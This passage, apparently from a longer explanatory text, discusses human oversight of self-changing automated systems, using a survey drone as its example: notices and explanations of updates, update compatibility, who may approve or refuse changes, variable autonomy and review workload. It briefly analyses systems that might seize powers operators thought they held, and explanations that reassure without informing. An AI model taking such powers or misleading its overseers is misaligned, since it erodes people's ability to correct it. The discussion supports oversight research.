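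Operating hours from before the latest change can also be evidence about how safely the system changes itself. If the 3,000 hours included 30 self-changes and none led to a failure, the same reasoning puts the chance that any one change is harmful below about 10 per cent. This is weak reassurance, and it assumes that the next change will resemble the earlier ones and that a harmful change would have caused a failure within the 100 hours before the following change. If a drone had only ever adjusted its height, engineers could learn little from its record about what will happen when it first learns to perch.

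### Surprises and updates

Pilots encountered unexpected behaviour from automated systems long before such systems could change their own functions. Researchers call this automation surprise. Everett Palmer's 1996 case study, *Oops, it didn't arm*, describes two examples from airliner simulators. In one, the captain had set the autopilot to level off at 5,000 feet. Just as it began to do so, he adjusted the rate of climb. This cancelled the levelling-off, and the aircraft climbed past 5,000 feet.

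This case fails the same-situation test because the autopilot's program had not changed. The autopilot had switched between modes in which the same control does different things. If professional pilots can lose track of a machine that has a manual and does not change itself, people are unlikely to do better with one that rewrites its modes. The pilots could at least look up the behaviour afterwards and practise for it, but a system that has changed itself may have no manual entry for its new behaviour.

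*History-Aware Explanations*, by Parra-Ullauri, García-Domínguez and colleagues, says that self-adaptive systems are useful because they modify their own behaviour to deal with new conditions, and that they can be expected to surprise people for the same reason. It adds that users may not understand the behaviour or may not agree with it. An explanation helps only with the first problem. An operator might understand why a drone climbed and still object to it filming people's gardens, in which case they need the authority to refuse the change.

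A change can cause surprises even when it is an improvement. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues studied people who make decisions after seeing an AI system's recommendation (*Updates in Human-AI Teams*, 2019). To do this well, a person has to learn when the system tends to fail. The experiments showed that an update can make the AI more accurate and still make the person and the AI perform worse together. Participants played an abstract game called CAJA, which is described in another version of the same work, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019). Nobody had played it before, so differences in existing skill could not affect the results much.

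To measure this risk, Bansal and colleagues define a compatibility score. It is the share of the cases the old version got right that the new version also gets right:

compatibility = (cases both versions get right) ÷ (cases the old version gets right).

A made-up example shows why the score matters. The drone's software sorts 100 photographs into "nest" and "no nest". The old version gets 80 right, and all 20 of its mistakes are in photographs with deep shadow. The operator has noticed this, so they check the shadowed photographs themselves, always correctly, and accept the software's answer for the rest. Two possible updates would each get 90 right. Update A fixes 10 of the mistakes in shadow and makes no new ones. Update B fixes all 20 but makes 10 new mistakes in bright photographs.

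| Version | Right on its own | Compatibility with old version | Right with the operator's checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 80 | – | 100 |
| Update A | 90 | 80/80 = 1 | 100 |
| Update B | 90 | 70/80 = 0.875 | 90 |

After update B, the operator still checks the shadowed photographs, which no longer need checking, and accepts the 10 new mistakes. Although the software alone gets 10 more photographs right than before, the software and operator together get 10 fewer right. If the operator learned where the new mistakes were, the two would again get 100 right, but a self-changing system may change again before that happens.

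The experiments are old and used AI that was simple by current standards. Modern systems make fewer mistakes on many tasks, but the effect depends on which cases the mistakes move to, so greater accuracy would shrink it without removing it. The greater limitation is that people played a short, unfamiliar game. Drivers whose cars receive new software overnight use those cars for years, so they have more time to relearn how the cars behave, with more at stake while they do. A driver might notice a change in the braking on the first morning, but might not notice for months if the change only affects how the car treats a parked lorry on a bend.

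### Colleagues change too

People accept a lot of change from each other, such as when a colleague comes back from a course with new methods or a new dentist takes over a practice. So it is not obvious why change in a machine should threaten anyone's control.

Unlike the machine, a colleague who starts doing something differently will usually mention it, can answer questions about it, and has a fair idea of what would upset the people around them. A human surveyor who switched to a thermal camera would probably have thought of the gardens without needing a rule about them. Colleagues also change one at a time, whereas every drone in a fleet can adopt a new behaviour on the same night.

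People may also find it harder to get used to a machine than to a person. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) compared all-human teams with teams that had an "AI" member secretly controlled by a human expert. The teams with the supposed AI performed worse overall. The difference was not significant on easy tasks, but these teams seemed to do particularly badly on hard tasks, which need more coordination. The all-human teams also improved more with experience. A lack of expertise can hardly explain the gap, since an expert controlled the "AI", but limits on how it responded to its teammates may have contributed. The experiment suggests that people's long practice with changing colleagues will not automatically carry over to machines, although it did not test a teammate whose function changed.

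The comparison with colleagues still shows that people can work with a partner that changes if they are told about the changes, can ask about them, and can count on what matters most to them staying the same. Engineers have proposed ways to give users of self-changing systems each of these.

### Notices, and what they should compare

The simplest remedy is a notice of each change. For the reed bed, it might read, "The drone now surveys at 100 metres with the thermal camera, because 15 per cent of the birds took off at 50 metres. The gardens by the lake are now in view." The villagers care most about the last sentence, but a system is unlikely to include it. A system that generates notices from its own goals will tend to omit effects those goals don't cover, and none of the drone's goals covers privacy.

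Notices can also become too frequent to read. *Explainable Software for Cyber-Physical Systems (ES4CPS)* (2019), a report of a research seminar, describes a design that stores a record of every adaptation decision. Engineers of self-adaptive systems can understand this record, but other people would need a text version, and the design's developers planned to filter it to avoid overloading them. However, a filter that judges each change separately can miss a large total change. If the drone flies 2 metres higher after each flight, no single increase seems worth a notice, but after 25 flights it has gone from 50 metres to 100. A good filter would therefore compare the current behaviour with the last version the reader knew about.

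The comparison should also cover meaning, because differences in wording are a poor guide to differences in behaviour. Suppose the old rule allows the drone to film only if no people are in view *and* the operator agrees, and the new rule replaces "and" with "or". Comparing the texts would show only that one word changed, so the comparison should list the situations that the two rules treat differently. Of the four combinations of people in view or not and operator agreeing or not, the old rule allows filming in one and the new rule in three. The new rule also allows filming people with the operator's agreement, which the villagers would want to know about, and filming an empty reed bed without that agreement. If someone instead reworded the whole rule without changing any of the four answers, a comparison of meaning would show no difference.

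Software can do this exhaustively for small sets of precise rules, but many rules are imprecise. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite the British Highway Code, which tells drivers who have overtaken to return to the left promptly without cutting in. Two versions of a driverless car could both have that rule and leave very different gaps. The drone's rule has the same weakness, because "no people are in view" depends on software that detects people. If the drone retrains that software, the rule may permit different flights even though its wording is the same.

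For learned behaviour, engineers can run the old and new versions through the same recorded or simulated situations and list where they differ. This list is probably the most useful thing to put in a notice, since it shows people which of their expectations no longer hold. However, the comparison finds differences only in the situations the engineers try, and a system usually changes because it has encountered a situation they didn't try.

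### Explaining an adaptation

A notice describes what has changed, and an explanation also gives the reason. Researchers have designed systems that would produce such explanations themselves. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) sets out the best-known design, which is modelled on the MAPE-K loop. The system monitors itself and its surroundings, analyses whether anything needs explaining, builds an explanation and presents it. To build the explanation, it uses an explanation model, which records how events cause the system's reactions.

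This design leaves a gap when the system's function changes. If the system does something that the explanation model does not cover, a person or another system must add the new behaviour to the model before it can be explained. The explanation is then available only later or when the behaviour occurs again, although people need it most the first time. Designers could avoid the gap for a drone that picks from four prepared options by preparing an explanation for each. The gap is likely to remain for a perching manoeuvre that the drone has taught itself.

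Practice is well behind these designs. *Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026) reviewed 105 publications and found only 24 that met its definition of self-explainability, which requires a system to generate explanations of its own behaviour at runtime. The review applied the definition with some flexibility even to reach 24, and most of those designs are still largely concepts. The paper requires an explanation to give the behaviour, the features of the situation that led to it and at least one reason. Logs do not qualify, nor do heat maps that highlight the important parts of an image, because they leave the reader to work out the reason.

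One of the conceptual proposals in the review, by Bencomo and colleagues, would trace each behaviour back to the goal behind it. At the reed bed, it would connect the drone's climb to the limit on startled birds. The operator could then see that the drone was doing what they had asked, and that the limit might need changing.

Gajcin, Rosero and Dusparic (2026), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems*, built software that explains a decision by showing a similar situation in which the system would have decided differently. For instance, the explanation for a walking robot's left turn might be that the robot would have fallen into a hole if it had gone straight on. They tested four methods on a simulated bike-sharing scheme with five stations, in which a trained program moves bikes to where people need them. Each method found an explanation for 99 of 100 selected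 situations.

The methods differ in how soon they can explain a program that has changed. The fastest takes less than a millisecond per explanation, but it needs around 16 hours of training first, and 18 per cent of its explanations broke basic constraints, such as the limit on how many bikes a station can hold. The other three need no training and broke none of the constraints, but took between 35 seconds and just over three minutes per explanation. If the bike program changed itself every night, the fast method would probably need retraining every day, since it learns from examples of what the program does. The slower methods can examine the new version at once if they have a simulator to run trials in. They are fast enough for an operator who reviews changes in the morning, but not for one who has seconds to stop a drone.

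All these methods explain single decisions. They can show why the program sent six bikes to station 4 today, but after a change the operator also needs to know what it will do tomorrow that it would not have done last week. The evaluation measured properties of the explanations, such as speed and plausibility, and did not test whether they help anyone predict what the program will do. Gajcin and colleagues cite earlier controlled studies in which explanations of this kind improved users' understanding, but such work has mostly used games and other simple environments.

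### When an explanation is worth the delay

Explanations also take time to read. In *Explanations for Human-on-the-loop*, Li, Adepu and colleagues (2020) describe each explanation by its content, its effect on the operator and its drawbacks, which include delayed action and the chance that the operator will make a bad judgement. They then use a probabilistic model to calculate when giving an explanation would improve the overall result.

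In a simplified example of such a calculation, with invented figures, one in ten of the changes a system proposes is bad, and each bad change that goes through costs £1,000. Reading an explanation delays the system, which costs £20. For an experienced operator, the explanation raises the chance of stopping a bad change from 50 to 80 per cent. It is therefore worth 0.1 × 0.3 × £1,000 = £30, more than the delay costs, so the system should give it. For a new operator, the chance rises only to 60 per cent, so the explanation is worth £10 and the system should not give it.

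The delay can matter a great deal. *Model-Based Explanation For Human-in-the-Loop Security* (Garlan and Schmerl, 2020) deals with systems that plan their own defence while under attack, where a pause to read helps the attacker. But a calculation like this one values an explanation only by its effect on the present decision. It leaves out what the new operator would learn from the explanation and could use the next time the system proposes a change. Someone who never receives explanations because they are inexperienced will find it hard to gain experience. For preserving agency, it would be better to count that learning as a benefit, or to give the explanation afterwards, when the delay does no harm.

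### Explanations that reassure without informing

Explanations can also make people more willing to accept a system's mistakes. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020) tested, in experiments with more than 1,500 participants, whether explanations help people make better decisions with an AI system about as accurate as they are. Explanations improved joint accuracy when the AI was right and reduced it when the AI was wrong, so the net gain was minimal. People seem to have taken the explanations partly as a reason to agree. No form of explanation did significantly better than showing only how confident the AI was.

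Explanations from a system that changes itself could make people's decisions worse, rather than slightly better. Suppose an AI is right in 80 cases out of 100, again with invented figures. When it is right, its explanations raise people's accuracy from 90 to 94 per cent, and when it is wrong they lower it from 50 to 34 per cent. People gain 3.2 correct decisions and lose 3.2, so the explanations do no harm overall. If a self-change then makes the AI right in only 60 cases, and its explanations stay as persuasive as before, people gain 2.4 correct decisions and lose 6.4, a net loss of 4 in every 100. A test before the change would not have revealed this loss. Showing the AI's confidence may not solve the problem, because a change can leave the system as confident as before but less often right.

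The experiments predate today's language models, which can write a fluent explanation of almost anything. Fluency makes explanations easier to read and probably makes wrong ones more convincing, although the 2020 results cannot show by how much.

A fairly direct way to test whether an explanation informs people is to show it to them and ask them to predict what the system will do in new situations, including some where the new version fails. If their predictions do not improve, the explanation has not given them the knowledge they need to direct the system, however much they liked it. Beyer and colleagues found no standard way of evaluating self-explaining systems, so developers can choose a measure that suits them. A rating of trust would favour explanations that merely reassure people.

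### Updates that keep what people rely on

The last remedy is to limit the changes themselves, so that people have less to relearn. Bansal and colleagues propose retraining an AI system with an extra penalty for new mistakes. Ordinary training tries to minimise the total error. Their version minimises

total error + λ × (error on cases the old version got right),

where λ sets how much compatibility matters. In the nest example, update A makes 10 mistakes, none of them new, so it scores 10 whatever λ is. Update B makes 10 mistakes, all new, and scores 10 + 10λ. Any λ above zero therefore favours update A.

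Making an update more compatible can mean giving up some accuracy. An update C that makes only 8 mistakes, 6 of them new, scores 8 + 6λ, so training selects it over update A only when λ is below 1/3. Update C gets 92 photographs right on its own, against 90 for update A. But if the operator keeps checking the shadowed photographs as before, the total is 94 with update C and 100 with update A. Update C is therefore better for someone who relies on the software alone, but worse for this operator until they learn its new mistakes. On three real data sets, the retraining method in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* made updates more compatible and kept their accuracy high, so developers can often gain some compatibility without losing much accuracy.

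Whether an update is compatible also depends on the user, since people rely on different things. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) tried to improve the balance between accuracy and compatibility by tailoring updates to each user. In one set of results, categories in a data set, such as "wife" and "own child", stood in for users. The best of eight tailored methods improved the balance by about 10 per cent on average, and the worst made it about 6 per cent worse. One method improved it by 72 per cent for one category and worsened it by 21 per cent for another. Tailoring can help, but a developer would have to check the result for each user.

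A self-adaptive system could in principle calculate a compatibility score before adopting a change, and reject the change if the score is too low. This works for sorting photographs, where each case has a right answer, but it is harder for a flight path. The villagers relied on the drone flying too low to see over their hedges, and nobody had recorded that as something the old version got right.

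The score also measures only whether correct behaviour is preserved, but people often adjust to a machine's faults. If a wheelchair pulls to the left, its user learns to hold the joystick slightly to the right. When the software corrects the pull, that habit steers them into a door frame. The correction would still get a perfect score of 1, because the new version does nothing wrong that the old one did right. The user needs to hear about the change before setting off, and would probably want to practise in an empty room.

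## Who may start, approve or refuse a change

A wheelchair user may be told that the chair is about to correct its pull to the left, but have no way to refuse the change. To have a say, the user needs authority over adaptation, which is the recognised right to decide whether a system changes and what its changes are for. Authority is different from ability. A passer-by could bring down the reed-bed drone without having any authority over it, and the operator keeps full authority even while asleep and unable to act.

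This authority includes four powers, which different people can hold separately.

| Power | What its holder can do | Who held it at the reed bed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Set a change in motion | The managing system |
| Approve | Let a change take effect that could not do so otherwise | Nobody, since the drone needed no approval |
| Refuse | Stop a change or reverse it | The operator, but only after landing |
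| Set the goal | Decide what the changes are for | The operator |

Any one of the powers to start, approve or refuse a change may achieve little without the others. For example, a nurse who can only approve or refuse the changes a pump proposes cannot get any other change.

Being able to refuse a change is of limited use to someone who cannot also set the goals. Suppose the operator rules out the flight at 100 metres because of the gardens. None of the drone's other three options meets all four goals, so the loop has no acceptable plan until someone relaxes a goal. Only someone with the power to set goals can choose whether the drone should startle more birds or photograph fewer reeds.

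### Adaptive and adaptable automation

Since the 1990s, researchers have studied who has the power to start a change, mainly for changes in how a person and a machine divide the work. In adaptive automation, the system decides when the division changes, as when a car takes over the steering because its driver looks away. In adaptable automation, the person decides, for example by pressing a button to have the car take over.

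The case for adaptive automation starts with the risk that people won't ask for help when they need it. They tend to be overconfident and inaccurate when they estimate their own performance and workload, according to the literature review in *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022). Asking also takes effort when they have least to spare. In a 2018 driving study, *Adaptive automation*, drivers reported the lowest workload when automatic steering stepped in while they were visually distracted. Another version steered until the driver became distracted and then forced them to take back control, which raised the demands on them when they were already distracted. The automatic steering never failed in this study, which made automation look better. *A Neuroergonomics Approach to Mental Workload, Engagement and Human Performance*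 reports similar benefits in air traffic control, where controllers performed better when measurements of their mental state triggered extra assistance.

Adaptable automation looks better when a system that starts its own changes picks the wrong moment. *Should Steering Settings be Changed by the Driver or by the Vehicle* (Melman, Weijerman and colleagues, 2022) reviews earlier comparisons, which had mixed results. In one, changes started by the machine raised workload, and people liked them less because they found the triggers confusing or inappropriate. Other researchers credit adaptable automation with greater confidence, a stronger sense of control and fewer surprises. It also lets people with different preferences use the same machine differently. But people who can choose do not always stay involved. In the comparison with the confusing triggers, they often picked the highest level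 of automation and then had little to do.

In their own experiment, Melman and colleagues had 24 drivers aged 22 to 30 drive in a simulator at a fixed 100 kilometres an hour. The steering had a slow setting suited to straight roads and a fast one suited to curves. In the fast setting, the same turn of the steering wheel turned the front wheels twice as far. In one version, the car switched between the settings at preset places. In another, the driver switched with a button, and an arrow appeared on the dashboard at the same places to suggest switching.

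In the curves, drivers kept to their lane better and reported less effort when the car switched the setting itself, partly because some drivers with the button spent time in the wrong setting and all of them had to think about when to press it. Effort during overtaking did not differ significantly between the two versions, and neither did scores on a standard workload questionnaire for the whole drive. Twelve drivers ranked the automatic version best of the four systems they tried, but ten ranked it third or fourth, while four ranked the button version that low. When asked directly, 13 of the 24 drivers said they would rather change the setting themselves.

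The test was favourable to both the car and the drivers with the button. The car switched at sensible places because the experimenters had designed the road, and the drivers received the same advice. On an unprepared road, the car might switch at the wrong time and the driver might have no arrow to follow.

Two other studies found little downside to letting a system take the initiative. *Your Eyes Controlled the Game* (2025) compared a virtual-reality training game in which a model adjusted the difficulty, using eye-tracking and physiological data, with one in which the player adjusted it. Players' workload ratings did not differ significantly (F(1,50) = 1.87, p = 0.177), but the statistic implies slightly more than 50 participants, so the study could have missed a modest difference. In *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), people operated a remote-controlled system with both hands while it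 adjusted its help to their emotional state. Their ratings of control did not suggest that the help had weakened their sense of agency, though they were slightly less satisfied overall than a comparison group.

So adaptive automation seems better for performance and workload if its triggers are good, and the evidence on perceived control does not clearly favour either side. It is less clear how far this applies to systems that change their own functions. People often use such systems in conditions that nobody could fully describe in advance, where designers will find it hardest to choose good triggers. Melman's car also fails the same-situation test, since it always steered the same way at the same point on the road. A driver who disliked the fast setting got the slow one back at the next straight, but someone whose machine has relearned its behaviour may never get the old behaviour back.

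### Keeping the goal and handing over the plan

A person can also keep the power to set the goal and leave the planning to the machine. In *Enhancing Human-in-the-Loop Adaptive Systems through Digital Twins and VR Interfaces* (2021), Yigitbas, Karakaya and colleagues asked 14 people wearing virtual-reality headsets to make a robot arm sort three cubes by colour. With one method, they moved a virtual copy of the arm through every step, and the real arm repeated the movements. With the other, they put virtual cubes where they wanted the real ones to go, and a planning program worked out the movements. They then watched a simulation of the plan and approved it before the real arm moved.

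Setting the goal took an average of 112 seconds, compared with 172 for steering each step, and 10 of the 13 people who finished were faster with it. Participants also rated its usability at 80.5 out of 100, compared with 63.8 for steering. Some disliked seeing so little of the planning, and one complained that it "appears to work magically". The study is small, most participants had a technical background, and the paper reports no significance tests, so the results are only suggestive.

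These people gave up very little authority, because they set the goal and could reject the plan after seeing all of it. That works for a task with three cubes, but no simulation could show a drone's operator everything a relearned flight controller might do over the following month. Approving one flight would therefore not amount to approving the controller.

### Variable autonomy

A fixed limit on how much a system may do alone is awkward if conditions keep changing. *Let Me Take Over* (Methnani, Aler Tubella and colleagues, 2021) proposes variable autonomy, in which the level can move during use anywhere between full human control and full autonomy. Designers have to decide which aspects of autonomy can vary, who may change them, and when and why. These aspects include permissions (what the system may do without asking), obligations (which tasks it has) and capabilities (such as its access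 to information). At the reed bed, the operator could withdraw permission to use the thermal camera while still letting the drone choose its own height, which is more useful than a switch that turns all adaptation on or off.

Methnani and colleagues argue that variable autonomy ensures meaningful human control. To build a system with variable autonomy, designers must decide in advance who can take over what, and those people need enough information to do so. When something goes wrong, it should be possible to trace the decision to a person who can answer for it.

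Methnani and colleagues use the Apple Card as their main example. Some applicants complained that men received much higher credit limits than their wives, and those who appealed were told in effect that an algorithm had decided. New York's financial regulator did not find unlawful discrimination, but it criticised the lack of transparency and the poor response to appeals. Applicants had to wait six months before they could appeal. Methnani and colleagues think that a system with variable autonomy would have given a named person the information and power to step in.

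That is probably true, but a bank could also appoint that person without changing the algorithm's autonomy, so the example supports clear roles and a working appeal more than variable autonomy. "Ensures" is also too strong. Holding a role on an organisation chart does not give someone an understanding of a system that has changed since the chart was drawn up, and the tracing condition fails without that understanding. The paper reports no experiment and leaves quantitative analysis to later work.

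A harder problem is deciding who may change the level of autonomy. In what Methnani and colleagues call a human-initiative design, only the person may change it. In a mixed-initiative design, the system may also change it, so it could take powers the person thought they held. Language models could make this more common, since Li and colleagues list dividing a task between machine and person as a possible use of generative AI in self-adaptive systems.

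Methnani and colleagues point out that a person may be unresponsive or under extreme stress, which is a reason not to ban the system from ever raising its own autonomy. A reasonable compromise would let the system take more control in emergencies that people have named in advance, and only until someone takes it back. Letting the system hand over control at any time would also be a mistake, because people may not be ready for it. The distracted drivers who suddenly had to steer again formally gained control when they could make little use of it.

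### What the person contributes at each step

In *Extending MAPE-K to support Human-Machine Teaming* (2022), Cleland-Huang, Agrawal and colleagues give a person a role in every step of the loop, using their own rescue-drone system as the example.

| Step | What the person contributes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor | Goals, instructions and facts that the sensors lack | The missing person is wearing a red sweater |
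| Analyse | A judgement of what the drones are seeing and doing | The object on the video is not a person |
| Plan | Changes to the mission's goals or plans | A boat is close, so do not drop a float |
| Execute | Their own share of the work | Flying a drone by hand for a task it cannot do |
| Knowledge | Rules that the system keeps and uses | Which alerts must always appear on screen |

The system also collects data about the person, such as workload and response times, and can show fewer alerts if responses slow down. This may prevent overload, but it gives the system some influence over which changes the person gets a chance to refuse. Cleland-Huang and colleagues mark certain alerts as essential, so that they always appear. Notices that the system is changing its own functions should be marked essential too, at least when the person has the power to refuse the change.

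When a drone's camera detects what may be a drowning person but the reading is unreliable, the drone prompts a human to confirm or reject the sighting. If nobody answers within a waiting period, the system logs that the human failed to respond, and "responsibility reverts" to the drone. "The decision reverts" would be more accurate, since a drone cannot be held accountable for a mistake. Letting the drone proceed without an answer is sensible when somebody may be drowning, but it would be a poor default for a permanent change to the drone, where waiting until morning usually does less harm.

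Cleland-Huang and colleagues want people and drones to decide jointly, which is only possible when the two agree. They describe the alternative as a tug-of-war. In the crashes of Lion Air flight 610 and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, an automatic system wrongly registered the nose as too high and kept pushing it down while the pilots struggled to raise it. In a milder example, sunlight on a river disrupts a drone's sensors and triggers an emergency landing. The operator orders the drone to climb, and it does, but then it starts to land again. They propose detecting this cycle and restricting the drone's autonomy until a person restores it.

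When a system changes its own functions, the same contest can play out over days. If the reed-bed operator cancels the flight at 100 metres, the drone's stored model may select that flight again the next morning because it still scores best against the four goals. The operator would then have to refuse it every day. A refusal lasts only if the system stores it as a limit on later plans and keeps that limit until someone with authority lifts it.

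The extended loop is a design that has not been tested. Its developers illustrate it with their own drones and acknowledge that other settings may need different arrangements, especially where there is a single operator or stricter safety requirements.

### Opportunity, willingness and capability

Cleland-Huang's drones ask for help when their own readings are unreliable, but that condition doesn't establish whether the person is likely to be useful. Cámara, Moreno and Garlan (2015), in *Reasoning about Human Participation in Self-Adaptive Systems*, propose a way for a system to estimate this before involving anyone. Their example is software that collects readings from wind towers and solar panels. When new devices join and the computers in use are full, the system needs another computer. It can add one automatically or text an operator to do it by hand. The operator is slower but can also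 rearrange the existing devices, so the system gains capacity for 150 more requests a second instead of 80, at the same running cost.

The model has three parts. Opportunity is whether an operator is on site and not busy, and if there is no such operator the system does not ask. Willingness falls as stress rises, on a scale from 0 to 10:

willingness = (10 − stress) ÷ 10.

The operator's capability is scored from 0 to 1. It equals the training score if that score is between 0.4 and 0.8, a third of the score if it is lower, and 1 if it is higher. The chance that the operator succeeds is willingness × capability. At a stress level of 2, willingness is 0.8, so an operator with a training score of 0.7 has a 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 chance of success. With a training score of 0.3, the chance falls to 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The system compares the expected results of asking the operator and of going ahead alone.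 If it asks, it waits 50 seconds and then falls back on the automatic method.

In the model by Cámara and colleagues, asking the operator scored higher than automating in about 45 per cent of the combinations of stress and training, but never when training was below 0.4, at any level of stress. On their measure of overall benefit, always automating scored 112.75, always asking scored 114.66, and choosing the better option for each combination scored 118.17, about 4.8 per cent more than always automating. The paper gives the improvement as 7.94 per cent, but that is the gain over whichever option was worse in each combination. The formulas are illustrative, no people took part, and the averages treat every combination as equally common, so a real control room could gain more or less.

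The operator in this model has no authority over the change. They carry out a task that the system has decided to offer them, and a badly stressed operator will not receive the text. Cámara, Garlan and colleagues state explicitly in *Evaluating Trade-Offs of Human Involvement in Self-Adaptive Systems* that the involvement of operators should itself adapt to their training, attention and ability. This is a sensible way to allocate repair work, but if it also determined who may refuse a change, the system could exclude people when it judged them unlikely to help.

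### What asking is worth

A similar calculation can cover approval. Suppose that a system acting alone makes a successful change 85 per cent of the time. If a person answers in time, the success rate rises to 95 per cent. If the system waits and nobody answers, the delay reduces it to 70 per cent. Let p be the chance of a timely answer. Asking then succeeds with probability

0.95p + 0.70(1 − p) = 0.70 + 0.25p.

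This exceeds 0.85 only when p is above 0.15 ÷ 0.25, or 60 per cent. If the person answers in time on 80 per cent of occasions, asking gives a success rate of 90 per cent. If they answer in time on only 50 per cent, the success rate is 82.5 per cent, and the system would do better alone.

The threshold depends heavily on the other figures.

| Situation | Alone | Timely answer | Waiting in vain | Asking pays if p is above |
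|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 85% | 95% | 70% | 60% |
| Waiting does less harm | 85% | 95% | 80% | 33% |
| The machine improves | 93% | 95% | 70% | 92% |
| The machine matches the person | 95% | 95% | 70% | Never |

Designers can therefore make it worthwhile to ask people more often by making it safer to wait, for example by having a drone hover or continue its old flight. They can also raise p by preparing people before the system needs them, an idea discussed in *Hey! Preparing Humans to do Tasks in Self-adaptive Systems* (Li, Cámara and colleagues, 2021). But as the machine improves, the case for asking weakens and eventually disappears. Anyone who defends human authority only because people improve the results will then have to give up that defence.

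The calculation assumes that everyone already agrees on what success is. A person who refuses the flight over the gardens, even though it met all the drone's goals, is correcting the definition of success. A success rate based on the old definition cannot measure the value of that correction.

It also gives no weight to whether people made the decision themselves. In Melman's experiment, 13 of 24 drivers preferred to change the setting themselves even though the car did it better in curves, which suggests that many people care about this. Some may just have disliked being surprised by the car. A preference does not prove that authority matters morally, but ignoring that preference would need some justification.

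One way to include it is to add a value v whenever a person gets to decide. Asking is then the better choice when 0.70 + 0.25p + vp is greater than 0.85. If v is worth 5 percentage points of success, the threshold for p falls from 60 to 50 per cent. Even a machine that matched the person at 95 per cent would have to ask if p were above about 83 per cent. But v is hard to measure, and treating authority as a benefit means a large enough gain in performance can always outweigh it.

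The alternative is to reserve some decisions for a person, whatever the calculation shows. Before a wheelchair stops turning right near doors, for example, it would ask its user, and it would keep turning right if the user didn't answer. This seems correct for the wheelchair, because the change affects how the user moves through their own home and waiting does little harm. It would be wrong for the rescue drone, because someone else could drown while the drone waited for its operator to answer. When a server needs another computer, the authority of the person on shift probably has little value in itself. Eleven of Melman's drivers preferred to let the car decide, and respecting their authority would include letting them delegate it, provided they can take it back.

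### Forty changes an hour

Engineers have a practical objection to constantly asking people about changes. *Guidelines for Artifacts to Support Industry-Relevant Research on Self-Adaptation* (Weyns, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2022) draws on a survey of 113 practitioners and concludes that people should not take part in adaptation all the time, because they would become a bottleneck. It recommends supervision on the loop instead. The guidelines came from a workshop where 20 participants interpreted the survey answers, so they partly reflect the researchers' own view of what industry needs.

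If a system proposes 40 changes an hour and each takes three minutes to review, reviewing them takes 120 minutes an hour, which would fully occupy two reviewers. In practice, two would fall behind, because they would have no breaks and no spare time to clear the queue after a burst of proposals. With three reviewers, a standard queueing formula gives an average wait of 80 seconds before a review begins, assuming that proposals arrive at random and review times vary randomly around three minutes. The average decision would then arrive more than four minutes after the proposal, far too late for a system that waits only 50 seconds.

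Frequent requests can also make the results worse. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* describes an experiment by Cummings and colleagues in which people supervised a network of unmanned vehicles while an automatic planner kept revising the plans. Rapid replanning could increase the operators' workload and reduce the performance of the whole system. Hiring more reviewers would spread the work, but it would not help a lone operator at a reed bed. Three minutes is enough only if the reviewer is paying attention.

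One reply is to review changes by risk. If only 4 of the 40 changes need individual review, the work falls to 12 minutes an hour. But deciding which four is difficult. A drone that judged risk by its own goals would have classed the flight over the gardens as safe. Even a filter that caught 90 per cent of risky changes would miss about three in an eight-hour day if four came up every hour. It would be safer for people to define the risky categories themselves, such as any change to a camera or to the area in view, and to check a random sample of the rest. Sampling 3 of the other 36 changes would add 9 minutes an hour. One person could manage the total of 21 minutes alongside other work.

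Reviewing in batches saves time when changes resemble each other. If the 40 changes fall into five groups that take six minutes each, one person needs half an hour. The reviewer can also notice a gradual trend that they would miss in separate reviews. But the changes must either wait for the review or take effect before it, in which case the reviewer can no longer approve them in advance and can only reverse them. It may also be hard to refuse one change in a batch when later ones depend on it. Batches suit slow, reversible changes and would be little use in an emergency.

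The most ambitious of the three replies is for the operator to review the rules for change instead of each change. The operator might approve a rule that lets the drone climb to 80 metres when too many birds take off, so long as no garden comes into view. The drone could then apply the rule 40 or 4,000 times an hour without adding to the operator's work, as long as it stays within the permitted range. This keeps people in charge of what the changes are for, and it may be the only one of the three that would work for very fast systems. Software agents also raise the problem of repeated approvals, and reviewing rules could limit their requests.

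However, a rule is harder to judge than a single change. A reviewer can look at the pictures from the flight at 100 metres, but has to imagine every flight the rule would allow. The rule is also only as reliable as the software that recognises gardens. People who approve rules should therefore check some of the individual changes made under them, especially the first few, before a badly written rule has done much damage.

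## Being able to take over: attention, skill and time

A person can have full authority over a system's changes and still be unable to use it. Suppose the reed-bed drone drifts towards a power line while its operator, who is allowed to override it at any time, is sorting yesterday's photographs. To save the drone, the operator has to notice the drift, understand it, know which command will correct it and give that command in time. If the operator fails at any of these steps, the drone hits the line, just as it would if the operator had no authority to override it.

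A right to intervene is only as useful as the person's ability to exercise it. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that automation tends to weaken this ability in the people who will need it.

### The ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist, wrote mainly about industrial process plants, with some examples from aircraft. She begins with designers who see human operators as unreliable and want to remove them. The operators are left with the tasks the designers could not automate, which usually include watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

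Both jobs depend on abilities that people gain by running the process themselves, which the operator no longer does. An experienced operator can move a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while an inexperienced one leaves it oscillating around the target. After a long period of only watching, the experienced operator may perform like the inexperienced one. When operators do take over, something has probably gone wrong and the process needs unusual handling. Bainbridge's final irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in training.

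A company installs a computer because it decides faster and weighs more factors than a person can, and then asks a person to check its decisions. That person cannot confirm in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only judge whether the results look acceptable. If human judgement was too poor for the original task, it is hard to see why it should be good enough to check the computer's results.

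Bainbridge's paper is short and relies on studies from 1950 to the early 1980s, so its figures call for some caution. But its argument assumes only that skill fades without use and that takeovers come at difficult moments, and neither assumption depends on the technology of the time. Bainbridge also noted a concern that the automated plants of her day relied on operators who had once run them by hand, and that later generations would lack this experience. This part of the problem may have grown, since someone who starts work with a self-flying drone today may never have learned to fly one manually.

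### Skills that go out of date

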